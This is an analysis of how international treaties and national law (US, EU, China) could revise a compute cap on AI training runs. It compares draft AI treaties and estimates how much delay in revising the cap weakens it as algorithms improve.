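| "The agency shall issue a stricter rule when the treaty's cap falls" | 10^24 applies once the agency's rule takes effect | The agency may be late |
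| "No run may exceed the treaty's cap, as the conference may change it" | 10^24 applies on the date set under the treaty | In the United States, the most exposed to a constitutional challenge |

### Can a president agree to a lower cap alone?

The Senate's consent to an AI treaty would cover the treaty's adjustment clause, so a lower cap within the agreed range would not have to go back to the Senate. An amendment normally would, as the Kigali Amendment did. The Senate could attach conditions to its consent, such as requiring the president to consult it before voting for a cap below 10^24. But those conditions would not bind the other parties, which could still outvote the United States.

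Presidents also make executive agreements, which bind the United States internationally without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Congress approves some of them by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did with NAFTA. Others rest on the president's own powers or on existing law. The United States joined the Minamata Convention on mercury this way in 2013 because the government considered existing American law sufficient to comply with the convention.

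Existing law is unlikely to be sufficient for a training cap. The D.C. Circuit noted in the methyl bromide case that the executive can make agreements that limit its own conduct, within the statutes and treaties in force. A president could therefore promise that federal laboratories will stay below 10^24 FLOP, but would need a statute to impose the same limit on private companies. The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), after the International Court of Justice had ordered the United States to reconsider the convictions of certain Mexican prisoners. The Court held that the order did not bind Texas courts without legislation, and that the president could not make it binding on his own.

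A reporting duty needs less new law. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, an existing statute on industrial supplies for national defence, to make companies report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A later president can revoke a threshold that depends on an executive order, even if the treaty duty remains.

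It also matters whether Congress passes a statute before the Senate approves the treaty. Congress passed a statute on HFCs in December 2020, 21 months before the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment, so EPA was already limiting HFCs when the treaty duty began. If the Senate approved an AI treaty first and Congress then failed to pass a statute, the United States would have a duty to other countries to apply a cap that it could not impose on its own companies.

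### How the European Union prepares its vote

Under Article 218(9) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, the European Commission proposes the position the EU will take in a treaty body, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, adopts it. The procedure applies when the body is to adopt "acts having legal effects", unless those acts change the agreement's institutions. The European Parliament is informed but has no vote. A decision to lower an AI cap would fit this procedure, but a change to the conference's voting rules would probably need the full procedure for a new agreement.

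The EU's highest court interpreted "legal effects" broadly in case C-399/12, which concerned recommendations of the International Organisation of Vine and Wine. These non-binding recommendations cover winemaking and laboratory tests. In 2012, 21 EU member states belonged to the organisation, but the EU itself was only a guest. The Council adopted an EU position on a set of draft recommendations and told those 21 states to vote accordingly.

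Germany challenged the Council's decision, arguing that Article 218(9) applied only to agreements to which the EU was a party, and only to acts that were binding in international law. The court's adviser, the Advocate General, agreed on both points, but the judges rejected both (Peers, 2014). The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2014) found that Article 218(9) applied because the recommendations could decisively influence EU law through the way EU regulations used them. One regulation made the organisation's test methods the legal methods for analysing wine in the EU, and another provision required the Commission to "base itself" on the recommendations when it authorised winemaking practices.

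This reasoning could cover an AI body that only recommends tests. If EU law required developers to use the body's current test, ministers would need to agree on a common position before each new version, even if the AI treaty called the test voluntary. That would make technical staff less likely to accept a legal duty by accident, but it would slow the work. *International organizations soon blocked by EU's external powers?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2014), a comment on the case, warned that the ruling could make other international organisations less efficient.

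The history of the wine vote gives some support to this concern. After two of its proposals had failed in the Council, the Commission made a third on 27 April 2012. Ministers adopted a compromise 52 days later, four days before the organisation met. The specimen AI clause gives parties 60 days' notice of a proposal, so at the same pace the EU would finish with about a week to spare. The Council also told the member states to request a postponement if new scientific information was likely to affect the EU's position. If all 27 EU states were among the 60 parties to an AI treaty, they would have 45 percent of the votes, more than enough to defeat a motion that needs three quarters. A new test result published during the meeting could therefore delay the whole conference.

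The EU can avoid some of this delay when it joins the treaty. Article 218(7) lets the Council authorise its negotiator in advance to approve changes that a treaty body adopts, and to set conditions on that authority. The Council could let the Commission accept any cap between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP without a new Council decision, and still decide on any lower cap itself.

A conference decision to lower the cap can become part of EU law without ratification. Since a 1990 case in which a Turkish worker claimed rights against the Dutch government, the Court of Justice has held that people can rely on a treaty body's decisions if those decisions are clear and unconditional. Punishing a company for breaking a conference decision, however, would almost certainly require legislation.

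The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP does not prohibit anything, so a ban would need a new law from the European Parliament and the Council. That law could let the Commission lower the cap later, but EU law allows such delegation only for "non-essential" elements. An opponent could argue that the number is the most essential part of a ban, so the legislators should at least set the range of permitted caps themselves.

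### What Chinese law requires

China's 1990 Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties divides decisions on treaties between the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress and the State Council, the central government. The Standing Committee decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements, including political treaties, agreements that differ from Chinese law and any treaty whose parties have agreed that it needs ratification. The State Council can approve other agreements, and it decides whether to accept multilateral treaties that contain an acceptance clause.

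In China, an AI treaty with a binding cap would probably go to the Standing Committee. Article 19 of the country's 1990 law requires amendments to follow the procedure for the original treaty, with any necessary changes, so an amendment to the cap would normally go there too. The law has no separate rule for technical changes that a conference adopts under a power in the treaty. It is reasonable to think that such a change needs no new ratification, because China accepted the power when it joined, but the law does not settle the point.

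China's past practice has varied. The 2007 adjustment of the HCFC limits bound China without ratification. Because of China's declaration under the Stockholm Convention, the nine chemicals added in 2009 needed the Standing Committee's approval, which came in August 2013. China deposited an instrument of acceptance for the Kigali Amendment in 2021, and under the 1990 law the State Council decides on acceptance. The procedure therefore depends largely on the treaty's wording and on any declaration China makes when it joins.

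In 2023, China added more detailed administrative rules that mainly concern the State Council's part in making treaties, according to China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations for Conclusion of International Treaties*. The rules list ten types of treaty that must go to the Standing Committee. Treaties that involve vital national interests, including security, must also be reported to the Communist Party's Central Committee before China concludes them, according to a summary by China's State Council. For an AI treaty, this political approval could matter more than the Standing Committee's vote.

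Binding Chinese companies would still require a domestic rule. China has no single law on how treaties apply at home. Ji's *China and Global Environmental Governance* describes fragmentary provisions spread across hundreds of legal texts. The State Council's 2010 regulation on ozone-depleting substances lets the environment ministry and other departments revise the list of controlled chemicals. An AI regulation could let a ministry revise the compute cap in the same way.

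Whether a regulation is enough depends on the intended penalty. Under the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), only a law can define crimes and their punishments or impose penalties that restrict personal freedom. A regulation could probably provide for fines or the closure of a data centre, but imprisoning an executive who ignored the cap would require a law from the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee.

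### A checklist for a lower compute cap

Before its first vote on a new cap, a government should be able to answer these questions:

1. *Which statute contains the number?* It should set the same range as the treaty, so that a cut from 10^25 to 10^24 needs no new legislation. It should also cover the treaty's counting rules. Otherwise a company could exceed the treaty's cap while staying within a national cap that counts fewer operations.

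2. *Which agency can revise it, and by when?* The Clean Air Act requires EPA to follow a faster phase-out but sets no deadline for doing so. An AI statute should require the new rule to take effect on the date when the new cap binds the state.

3. *When does the agency start?* EPA took 120 days to turn its draft methyl bromide rule into a final one. Under the specimen clause, a new cap binds parties 90 days after the depositary's notice, so an agency that waited for the notice would be a month late. If it published a draft when the secretariat circulated the proposal, it would have at least 150 days.

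4. *How do developers find out?* The agency should publish the new figure, the date and the counting rules, and write to every developer with a registered run. Data centre operators should pass the notice on to customers who rent large numbers of chips, since a foreign developer may not follow the official journal.

5. *Who can make the agency act?* Under the Clean Air Act, anyone can petition EPA for a faster phase-out, and EPA has 180 days to reply. An AI agency should reply much sooner, and the statute should specify who can take it to court. Given NRDC's difficulties, a general right to sue might not be enough in the United States.

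6. *Are there exemptions for national security?* The Clean Air Act lets the president exempt certain ozone-depleting chemicals for up to a year at a time, but only as far as the Montreal Protocol allows. He must tell Congress within 30 days. An AI exemption without the same link to the treaty could let the government's own contractors ignore the cap.

7. *What happens to training runs already under way?* The ozone rules let owners keep using old refrigerators after production of the coolant ends. A half-finished training run is a harder case, because finishing it creates the very model that the new cap is meant to prevent.

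The specimen clause protects an unfinished run only if the run ends within six months of the new cap taking effect. For example, if the depositary announces on 2 April that a cap of 10^24 FLOP will take effect on 1 July, the clause protects an unfinished run only if it ends within six months of 1 July.

| Start | Planned end | Planned total | Result under the specimen clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 1 September | 8 × 10^24 FLOP | The developer may finish |
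| 1 March | 1 March of the next year | 8 × 10^24 FLOP | The developer must stop by 1 January |
| 30 June | 26 July | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | The developer may finish, despite almost three months' warning |

The run that starts on 30 June shows a weakness in the clause. At the speed assumed in the opening example, a data centre with 10,000 chips could complete three runs of almost 10^25 FLOP during the 90-day notice period and start a fourth on the last day. A government can prevent most of this by protecting only runs that began before the depositary's notice, since national law may be stricter than the treaty. Developers would lose the notice period for new runs, but they would have known about the proposal for at least two months.

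The developer that has to stop on 1 January will have used about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP by then and will own a partly trained model whose training compute exceeds the new cap. National law should let it keep the model only if any further training counts toward the original total. Otherwise the developer could call the remaining two months of training a new run of 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or split them into two runs that each stay below the cap.

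The statute and every permit should state from the start that a lower cap can shorten a permitted run. Otherwise, if an AI agency issues a permit for a two-year run, a court might protect the developer from a later cut in the cap. The D.C. Circuit did something similar in 2010, when it struck down part of EPA's new HCFC rules because the agency had disregarded trades in production allowances that it had already approved.

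## Testing the draft AI treaties

A national law can keep up with an international cap only if the treaty settles who may change the cap and when the new figure takes effect. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review by Scholefield, Martin and Barten of proposals from 2023 onwards, found that the thresholds in AI treaty proposals are generally meant to be revised, with suggested intervals ranging from a couple of months to a year. National governments have tended to give the job of revising thresholds to a single agency, which a treaty lacks unless its drafters create one. President Biden's order on AI, for example, left revisions to the Secretary of Commerce.

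MIRI has published two versions of its treaty. The one by Scher and colleagues puts the United States and China in charge, while *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, sets up an agency open to all states. Miotti's treaty for a compute cap is older and much shorter. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends an agreement with a five-year term. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general convention with separate protocols on specific problems. The Council of Europe's AI convention has no cap, but it is the only one of these six texts that governments have adopted.

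| Text | Who can change the cap | How soon | Parties that the change binds | If there is no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, two-power draft | A technical body, unless the United States or China vetoes the change | At once in an emergency; otherwise no fixed time | All | The old cap applies |
| MIRI, multilateral draft | A technical secretariat, with a majority of a 15-member council | At once in an emergency; otherwise after a council vote | All | The old cap applies |
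| Miotti | An agency that the parties have yet to create | No fixed time | Until the agency exists, only those that accept an amendment | The old cap applies |
| Finke | The parties, by agreeing on conditions for raising it | After five years | All | The agreement ends |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Left to a protocol | Left to a protocol | Those that join the protocol | Left to a protocol |
| Council of Europe | No cap; an amendment needs approval by a committee of ministers and acceptance by every party | 30 days after the last acceptance | All | The existing text applies |

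### The two MIRI drafts

In both MIRI drafts, a Director-General heads the technical body and can change a FLOP threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless an Executive Council approves it. The drafts differ mainly in who sits on that council.

In the two-power draft, the council starts with two members, the United States and China. They decide by consensus, and each can veto the technical body's decisions. The council may invite other parties to its discussions, but they have no vote. In the multilateral draft, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats on the council, and the parties elect ten more members for two-year terms. No member has a veto. If the council can't reach consensus within 24 hours, it decides by a majority of those present and voting.

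Suppose inspectors learn on 1 March of a new method that cuts the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of seven, and the Director-General lowers the cap the same day from 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the two-power draft, the old cap returns on 31 March if either the United States or China refuses to approve the new one. Under the multilateral draft, eight of the 15 council members can make the lower cap permanent even if both powers object. If only the minimum of ten members attend, six votes are enough, or fewer if some members abstain.

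Scher and colleagues defend the small council because it reflects who leads in AI and because an agreement is easier to modify when fewer governments have to approve. The second reason holds as long as the two powers want the same thing. Under the multilateral draft, the other governments can act without either of them, but an American government that rejects centralised control of AI would be unlikely to join a treaty whose limits six other governments could tighten.

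Deadlock under the two-power draft would also be less permissive than it appears from the table. Runs above 10^22 FLOP need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. If China refused to lower the cap from 10^24 to 10^23, American inspectors could still reject each new run between those figures, including runs in China. Chinese inspectors could do the same in the United States. Either power could therefore impose an effective cap of 10^22 on everyone by rejecting every new run above it. This might push the two governments to agree on a number, but it would also let either of them hold up the other's companies for commercial reasons.

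### Do "definitions" include the cap?

Article XIV of both drafts treats a change to the articles as an amendment, but it lets the technical body change "specific definitions and implementation methods" with the council's approval or subject to its veto. Whether that power covers the cap depends partly on where the drafters put the number.

In the two-power draft, Article II defines the "Strict Threshold" as 10^24 FLOP, and Article IV prohibits runs above it. The multilateral draft puts the cap in Article IV itself, among the parties' duties. On a strict reading, changing that figure would require an amendment, which any party could block. But Article IV also lets the technical secretariat modify "these thresholds", and a court would normally prefer a specific rule to a general one. The power to modify therefore probably covers the cap in both drafts. Adding the word "thresholds" to Article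 XIV would remove the doubt.

The multilateral draft has a worse problem with its lower threshold. The sentence about modifying "these thresholds" comes after the prohibitions but before the duty to report, which applies to runs "between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP". If the secretariat raised the cap to 10^25 and changed nothing else, a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would be legal and need no report, while a run of 5 × 10^22 FLOP would still have to be reported. The two-power draft avoids this because its reporting duty covers every run above a named threshold.

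Neither draft limits how far the cap can move. Both require an amendment for "fundamental revisions" to the purposes of the articles, which would probably prevent the technical body from raising the cap to 10^30 FLOP. But the body might be able to lower it to 10^19 without an amendment, since that would arguably serve the purpose of preventing superintelligence. A single H100 can perform that many operations in about three hours, so a cap that low would cover a large share of university research. A legislature that ratified either draft could not work out the strictest limit it was accepting.

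The multilateral draft also makes it harder to exempt one activity from the cap than to raise the cap for everyone. An exemption, such as one for training a medical model, takes two thirds of the council, or ten votes. Raising the cap takes only eight votes when all members are present. A government that failed to get an exemption for one hospital could therefore find it easier to propose a higher cap for every company.

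The two-power draft leaves unclear whether an ordinary change needs the council's approval or only the absence of its veto. Article III has the technical body propose changes, while Article XIV lets it make them subject to the council's veto. If the council's two members never discuss a proposed cap, the cap has no effect under Article III but applies to everyone under Article XIV. The draft also sets no deadline for a veto. It is unclear, too, whether one power can veto an emergency change on the first day or must wait for the 30 days to end. The commentary suggests that it can veto at once, in which case an emergency change lasts only as long as both powers accept it.

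### Ways around the 30-day limit

The 30-day limit on emergency changes keeps an official from rewriting the treaty alone, but the drafts leave at least two ways to avoid it. One is for the Director-General to impose the same cut again on day 31, since neither draft forbids repeating an emergency change. A clause barring a second emergency change for the same reason within a set period, such as six months, would prevent this.

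Both technical bodies can also order developers to pause "a training run or class of training runs" if monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour. The order lasts until the body considers the runs safe. Pausing all runs above 10^23 FLOP would have the same effect as cutting the cap by a factor of ten, with no time limit. Either council member could veto such an order under the two-power draft, but the multilateral draft requires no council vote. Judge Greenwood's objection in the whaling case applies here, since the safeguards on changing the cap do little if an official can reach the same result through another clause. The drafts could keep the power to pause individual runs and apply the 30-day limit to orders that cover a whole class.

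The two-power draft also has its technical body maintain a list of approved training methods, and developers may use only those methods above 10^22 FLOP. By removing a common method from the list, the body could stop most large training runs without changing the 10^24 FLOP cap.

An emergency cut would also apply to training runs already under way. Neither draft has a transitional rule, so a developer that had used 3 × 10^23 FLOP when the cap fell to 1.4 × 10^23 would be over the limit immediately. If the council then rejected the change, the developer could presumably resume after leaving its chips idle for a month. The drafters should require the developer to stop, and they should specify what happens to the partly trained model.

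### Who can amend the MIRI treaty

Under the two-power draft, an amendment takes effect as soon as the United States and China agree on it. They must send the text to the other parties with an explanation of its purpose. Other parties may recommend amendments, but the council does not have to adopt them. Every three years the council invites all parties to a review conference, which cannot make amendments.

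In a treaty with 60 parties, two governments could therefore bind the other 58 to a new prohibition, or abolish the review conferences. The argument from advance consent is weakest here because the council can change any part of the treaty.

The procedure may also be slower than it looks. The draft does not provide for ratification of amendments, but each government would probably wait for its legislature's approval before agreeing in the council. Only changes that both countries could treat as technical would be fast.

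By contrast, the multilateral draft lets any one party block an amendment. *Article XIV*, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, requires a third of the parties to support considering an amendment and all of them to accept it. If the Executive Council recommends the amendment, it takes effect for everyone unless a party rejects it within 90 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar no-objection procedure, but a rejection there leads to a vote in the conference, while under the draft it defeats the amendment.

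MIRI wants amendments to be difficult so that governments cannot weaken the treaty under short-term pressure. In its commentary, MIRI cites the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent, but says that amending that treaty requires only a majority of the parties. MIRI's stricter rule would also make mistakes harder to correct. For instance, if inference (running a finished model) became as dangerous as training, one government could block any new duty to limit it.

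The multilateral draft has a conference of all parties, which adopts and revises annexes on the council's recommendation. Each party has one vote and half the parties must attend, but the draft does not specify the majority required for a decision. The division of powers between the conference and the council is also unclear. The precise definition of an AI chip would be in an annex, but the council may approve changes to technical definitions proposed by the technical secretariat. Both bodies could therefore claim the power to decide which chips count as AI chips.

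The drafters admit on the website that they are "not well-versed in international law" and offer the text as an illustration. They also sensibly suggest fixing the treaty by grouping its definitions by importance and by how quickly technology may change them, and giving each group its own procedure.

A party that dislikes a new cap would gain little by leaving the treaty. Both drafts require 12 months' notice, during which the party has to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. After it leaves, the others may still use sanctions, sabotage or even military force against work on superintelligence in its territory. MIRI has a serious reason for these terms, since one departure could restart the race the treaty is meant to stop. But states normally find it easier to accept decisions they cannot veto if they have a right to withdraw. If a treaty makes withdrawal this difficult, governments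 will want much tighter limits on what the council can decide.

### Proposals that leave the procedure for later

Miotti's treaty sets a cap of 10^24 FLOP and requires the parties to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. The text explains why the cap will have to change but has no voting rule or amendment article. An international agency would eventually adjust the thresholds, but the parties promise only to negotiate in good faith to create it. The treaty enters into force after two ratifications, so it could apply for years without an agency.

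Until then, the Vienna Convention's default rules would apply, and a lower cap would bind only the parties that accepted it. If every party agreed on a new figure at a yearly conference, supporters could point out that the treaty describes 10^24 as a starting value that "will be updated over time", which is a better argument than they would have under a treaty with a permanent cap. This argument would not help them against five objectors, because the conference can review the number and discuss changes but cannot impose them.

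Lowering this cap could outlaw models that were lawful when trained, because the treaty prohibits countries from allowing the possession and use of models above the cap, as well as their development. If the cap fell to 10^23 FLOP, a company could no longer legally keep a model it had lawfully trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The MIRI drafts avoid this by limiting only new training. Miotti also defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers. Developers now train mostly on shorter numbers, so a company could argue that its run contained hardly any FLOP. The parties would need to correct the definition, and again there is no procedure for doing so.

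Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, in which passing a compute threshold triggers audits of the model and of its developer's security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. The threshold would mainly determine which models are audited, and each decision to pause development would concern a single model. An outdated threshold would therefore do less harm than it would in a prohibition, although dangerous models below it would still escape the audits.

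The difficulty shifts from setting the threshold to deciding on a pause. The treaty would have to specify how many votes a pause needs if, for example, five institutes consider a model too dangerous and three do not. It would also have to specify whether institutes abroad can stop a company whose own government's institute disagrees. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that testing is still an immature science, and cite the British institute's warning that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The outcome would therefore often depend on who bears the burden of proof. The researcher Luca Righetti wants tests that could convince policymakers that a model is dangerous, while Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to prove that their models are safe. If the institutes cannot agree, training continues under the first approach and stops under the second.

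Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a safety protocol that would sort AI into four levels of risk. The lowest would need no international rules, the second would require a licence, and only a joint international laboratory could develop systems at the third. States would prohibit the highest level until sufficient safety measures exist. A council would take the main political decisions, with advice from a scientific commission. They list a model text of the convention and its protocols as a next step, so the voting rules remain open.

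Levels of risk, like evaluation thresholds, do not go out of date as algorithms improve. But a developer cannot tell from the words "extreme risk" whether it may start a training run. Somebody would have to translate the levels into numbers or tests and revise those over time. If the protocol does not give the council that power, the parties will again argue about whether its decisions interpret the protocol or change it.

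Separate protocols would let willing states move first, and the paper suggests starting with a core group. The ozone treaties followed this pattern. Governments adopted a general convention that set no limits in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later. The drawback is that states must sign and ratify a second agreement before any numerical threshold binds them.

### An agreement that ends after five years

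Finke examines when governments should raise the cap, a question most drafts treat briefly. He compared arms control and environmental agreements, including the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement, and found none that listed conditions for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. They mainly regulate how a state can leave early.

His recommended agreement ends after five years. During that time, a new organisation works out conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions must cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. The parties then have to accept the conditions. If they cannot, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.

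Opponents could let the term run out, as with the WTO's fisheries agreement. Finke suggests that a chosen group of parties could decide instead if full agreement seems too unlikely. That would help if the group did not include the opponents. He also recognises that developers who expect the limits to expire would spend the last months preparing for larger runs. A better default would keep the existing cap in place until a large majority accepted the conditions for raising it.

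The conditions would be difficult to write, as Finke's examples show. One possible condition is that testers fail to trick a model into producing harmful output. In one trial, hired testers spent a total of 3,000 hours and none got past the safeguards in all ten test cases, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If the treaty had relied on the first test, the cap might have gone up just before the safeguards failed. Another possible condition is that AI causes few harmful incidents, but anyone who wanted to keep the limits could then cause some.

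Finke would let a party withdraw with four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. He bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a large AI data centre to date, so that a party could respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up. If no outside country could catch up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

His plan gives much less detail about tightening the cap. He accepts that AI will keep improving under a fixed cap as algorithms and data get better, but his recommendation includes no procedure for lowering the cap during the five years.

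### What governments have accepted so far

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its AI convention for signature on 5 September 2024. The convention's conference of the parties can discuss how the convention is working, consider amendments and recommend how to interpret and apply the text, but it cannot set a binding threshold.

An amendment needs the approval of the Committee of Ministers, which represents the Council of Europe's member states. Every party must then accept it, and it takes effect 30 days after the last acceptance. Canada and Japan have signed the convention but are not members of the Council, so they would have no vote on approval. The Doha Amendment, which three quarters of the parties had to accept, took eight years to enter into force. Requiring every party to accept would probably take even longer once the convention had many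 parties.

The convention requires each party to consider whether to ban or suspend uses of AI it finds incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The conference could recommend that governments pay special attention to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. After the whaling judgment, a party might have to consider that recommendation seriously, but it could still decide against a ban. It also does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security.

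The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. It was not yet in force a year after it opened for signature. The weakness of its conference suggests that the MIRI drafts, with their immediate changes and binding council votes, go far beyond what governments have recently been willing to sign. It does not prove that states would refuse a stronger conference for a cap, because the convention's negotiators wanted general principles that many different governments could accept.

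### What a delay costs

The harm from a slow procedure depends on how fast algorithms improve. If algorithms become g times more efficient each year, a delay of D years makes a fixed cap g^D times too high.

The Kigali Amendment entered into force 26 months after its adoption. With g = 3, a delay of that length gives a factor of 3^(26/12), or about 11. At the end of it, a developer could stay under a cap of 10^25 FLOP and train a model that would have needed 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP when the conference adopted the cap. The table applies the same formula to the other procedures. Its last column assumes that limits on research slow progress to 1.5x a year, an invented figure.

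| Procedure | Delay | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI emergency change | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Specimen clause for an AI cap | 150 days | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Any procedure that takes half a year | 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| CITES, if a meeting is due | 240 days | 2.1 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, no objection | Up to about 1 year | 3 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Montreal Protocol, HCFC adjustment | 14 months | 3.6 | 8.1 | 1.6 |
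| Chemical Weapons Convention, Novichoks | 600 days | 6.1 | 19 | 1.9 |
| MARPOL, annex | At least 22 months | 7.5 | 27 | 2.1 |
| Kigali Amendment | 26 months | 11 | 49 | 2.4 |
| WTO fisheries agreement | 39 months | 36 | 340 | 3.7 |
| Finke's first term, with no change to the cap | 5 years | 240 | 7,800 | 7.6 |

The delays for Kigali and the fisheries agreement start at adoption, so they leave out the years of negotiation before it. Most of the others start at the formal proposal, so the gap between fast and slow procedures is wider than the table shows.

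The formula also assumes that the cap was right at the start of the delay, that progress is steady, and that an estimate from tests of text prediction applies to dangerous abilities. It leaves out gains from computation after training. The larger figures deserve little trust, because nobody knows whether algorithms can keep improving at 6x a year for five years. The formula is even less reliable for longer delays. Over the eight years of the Doha Amendment, it gives a factor of about 7,000 at g = 3 and almost two million at g = 6.

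Limits on research would make slow procedures much less harmful. At g = 1.5, the cap would weaken by a factor of only 2.4 even on the Kigali timetable. This is a good argument for the MIRI drafts' restrictions on research, if governments can enforce them. But g could rise. Scher and colleagues warn that AI systems may take over much of the work of improving AI, and a treaty designed for slow progress would then fall behind quickly.

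The time between revisions adds to the delay. Suppose the conference lowers the cap once a year under the specimen clause, each time to a figure that is correct on the day it is proposed. Just before the next cut takes effect, the cap in force is a year and five months old and about 4.7 times too high at g = 3, or 12.5 times at g = 6. Meeting more often can therefore matter as much as shortening the notice period.

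A conference can compensate for steady progress by setting a cap to suit the date it takes effect. If it expects g = 3 and knows that a new cap will take effect in 150 days, it can propose a figure 1.6 times lower than the one it wants today. The cap will then be off only if the forecast is wrong. If g turns out to be 6, the cap will be too high when it takes effect, but only by a factor of 2^(150/365), or 1.3. With Kigali's 26-month delay, it would be 4.5 times too high. If g turns out to be 1.5, the cap will be too low by the same factors and will prohibit models that the conference meant to allow.

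Nobody can forecast a sudden advance. If one as large as the transformer came the day after a cut, the conference would need at least five months to correct the cap under the specimen clause. In that time, a data centre with 10,000 chips at the speed in the opening example could complete about 50 runs of 10^24 FLOP. The emergency power in the MIRI drafts could stop those runs on the first day. It is therefore worth including in a treaty, provided the Director-General can use it only to lower the cap, only within an agreed range, and only once for any given reason.
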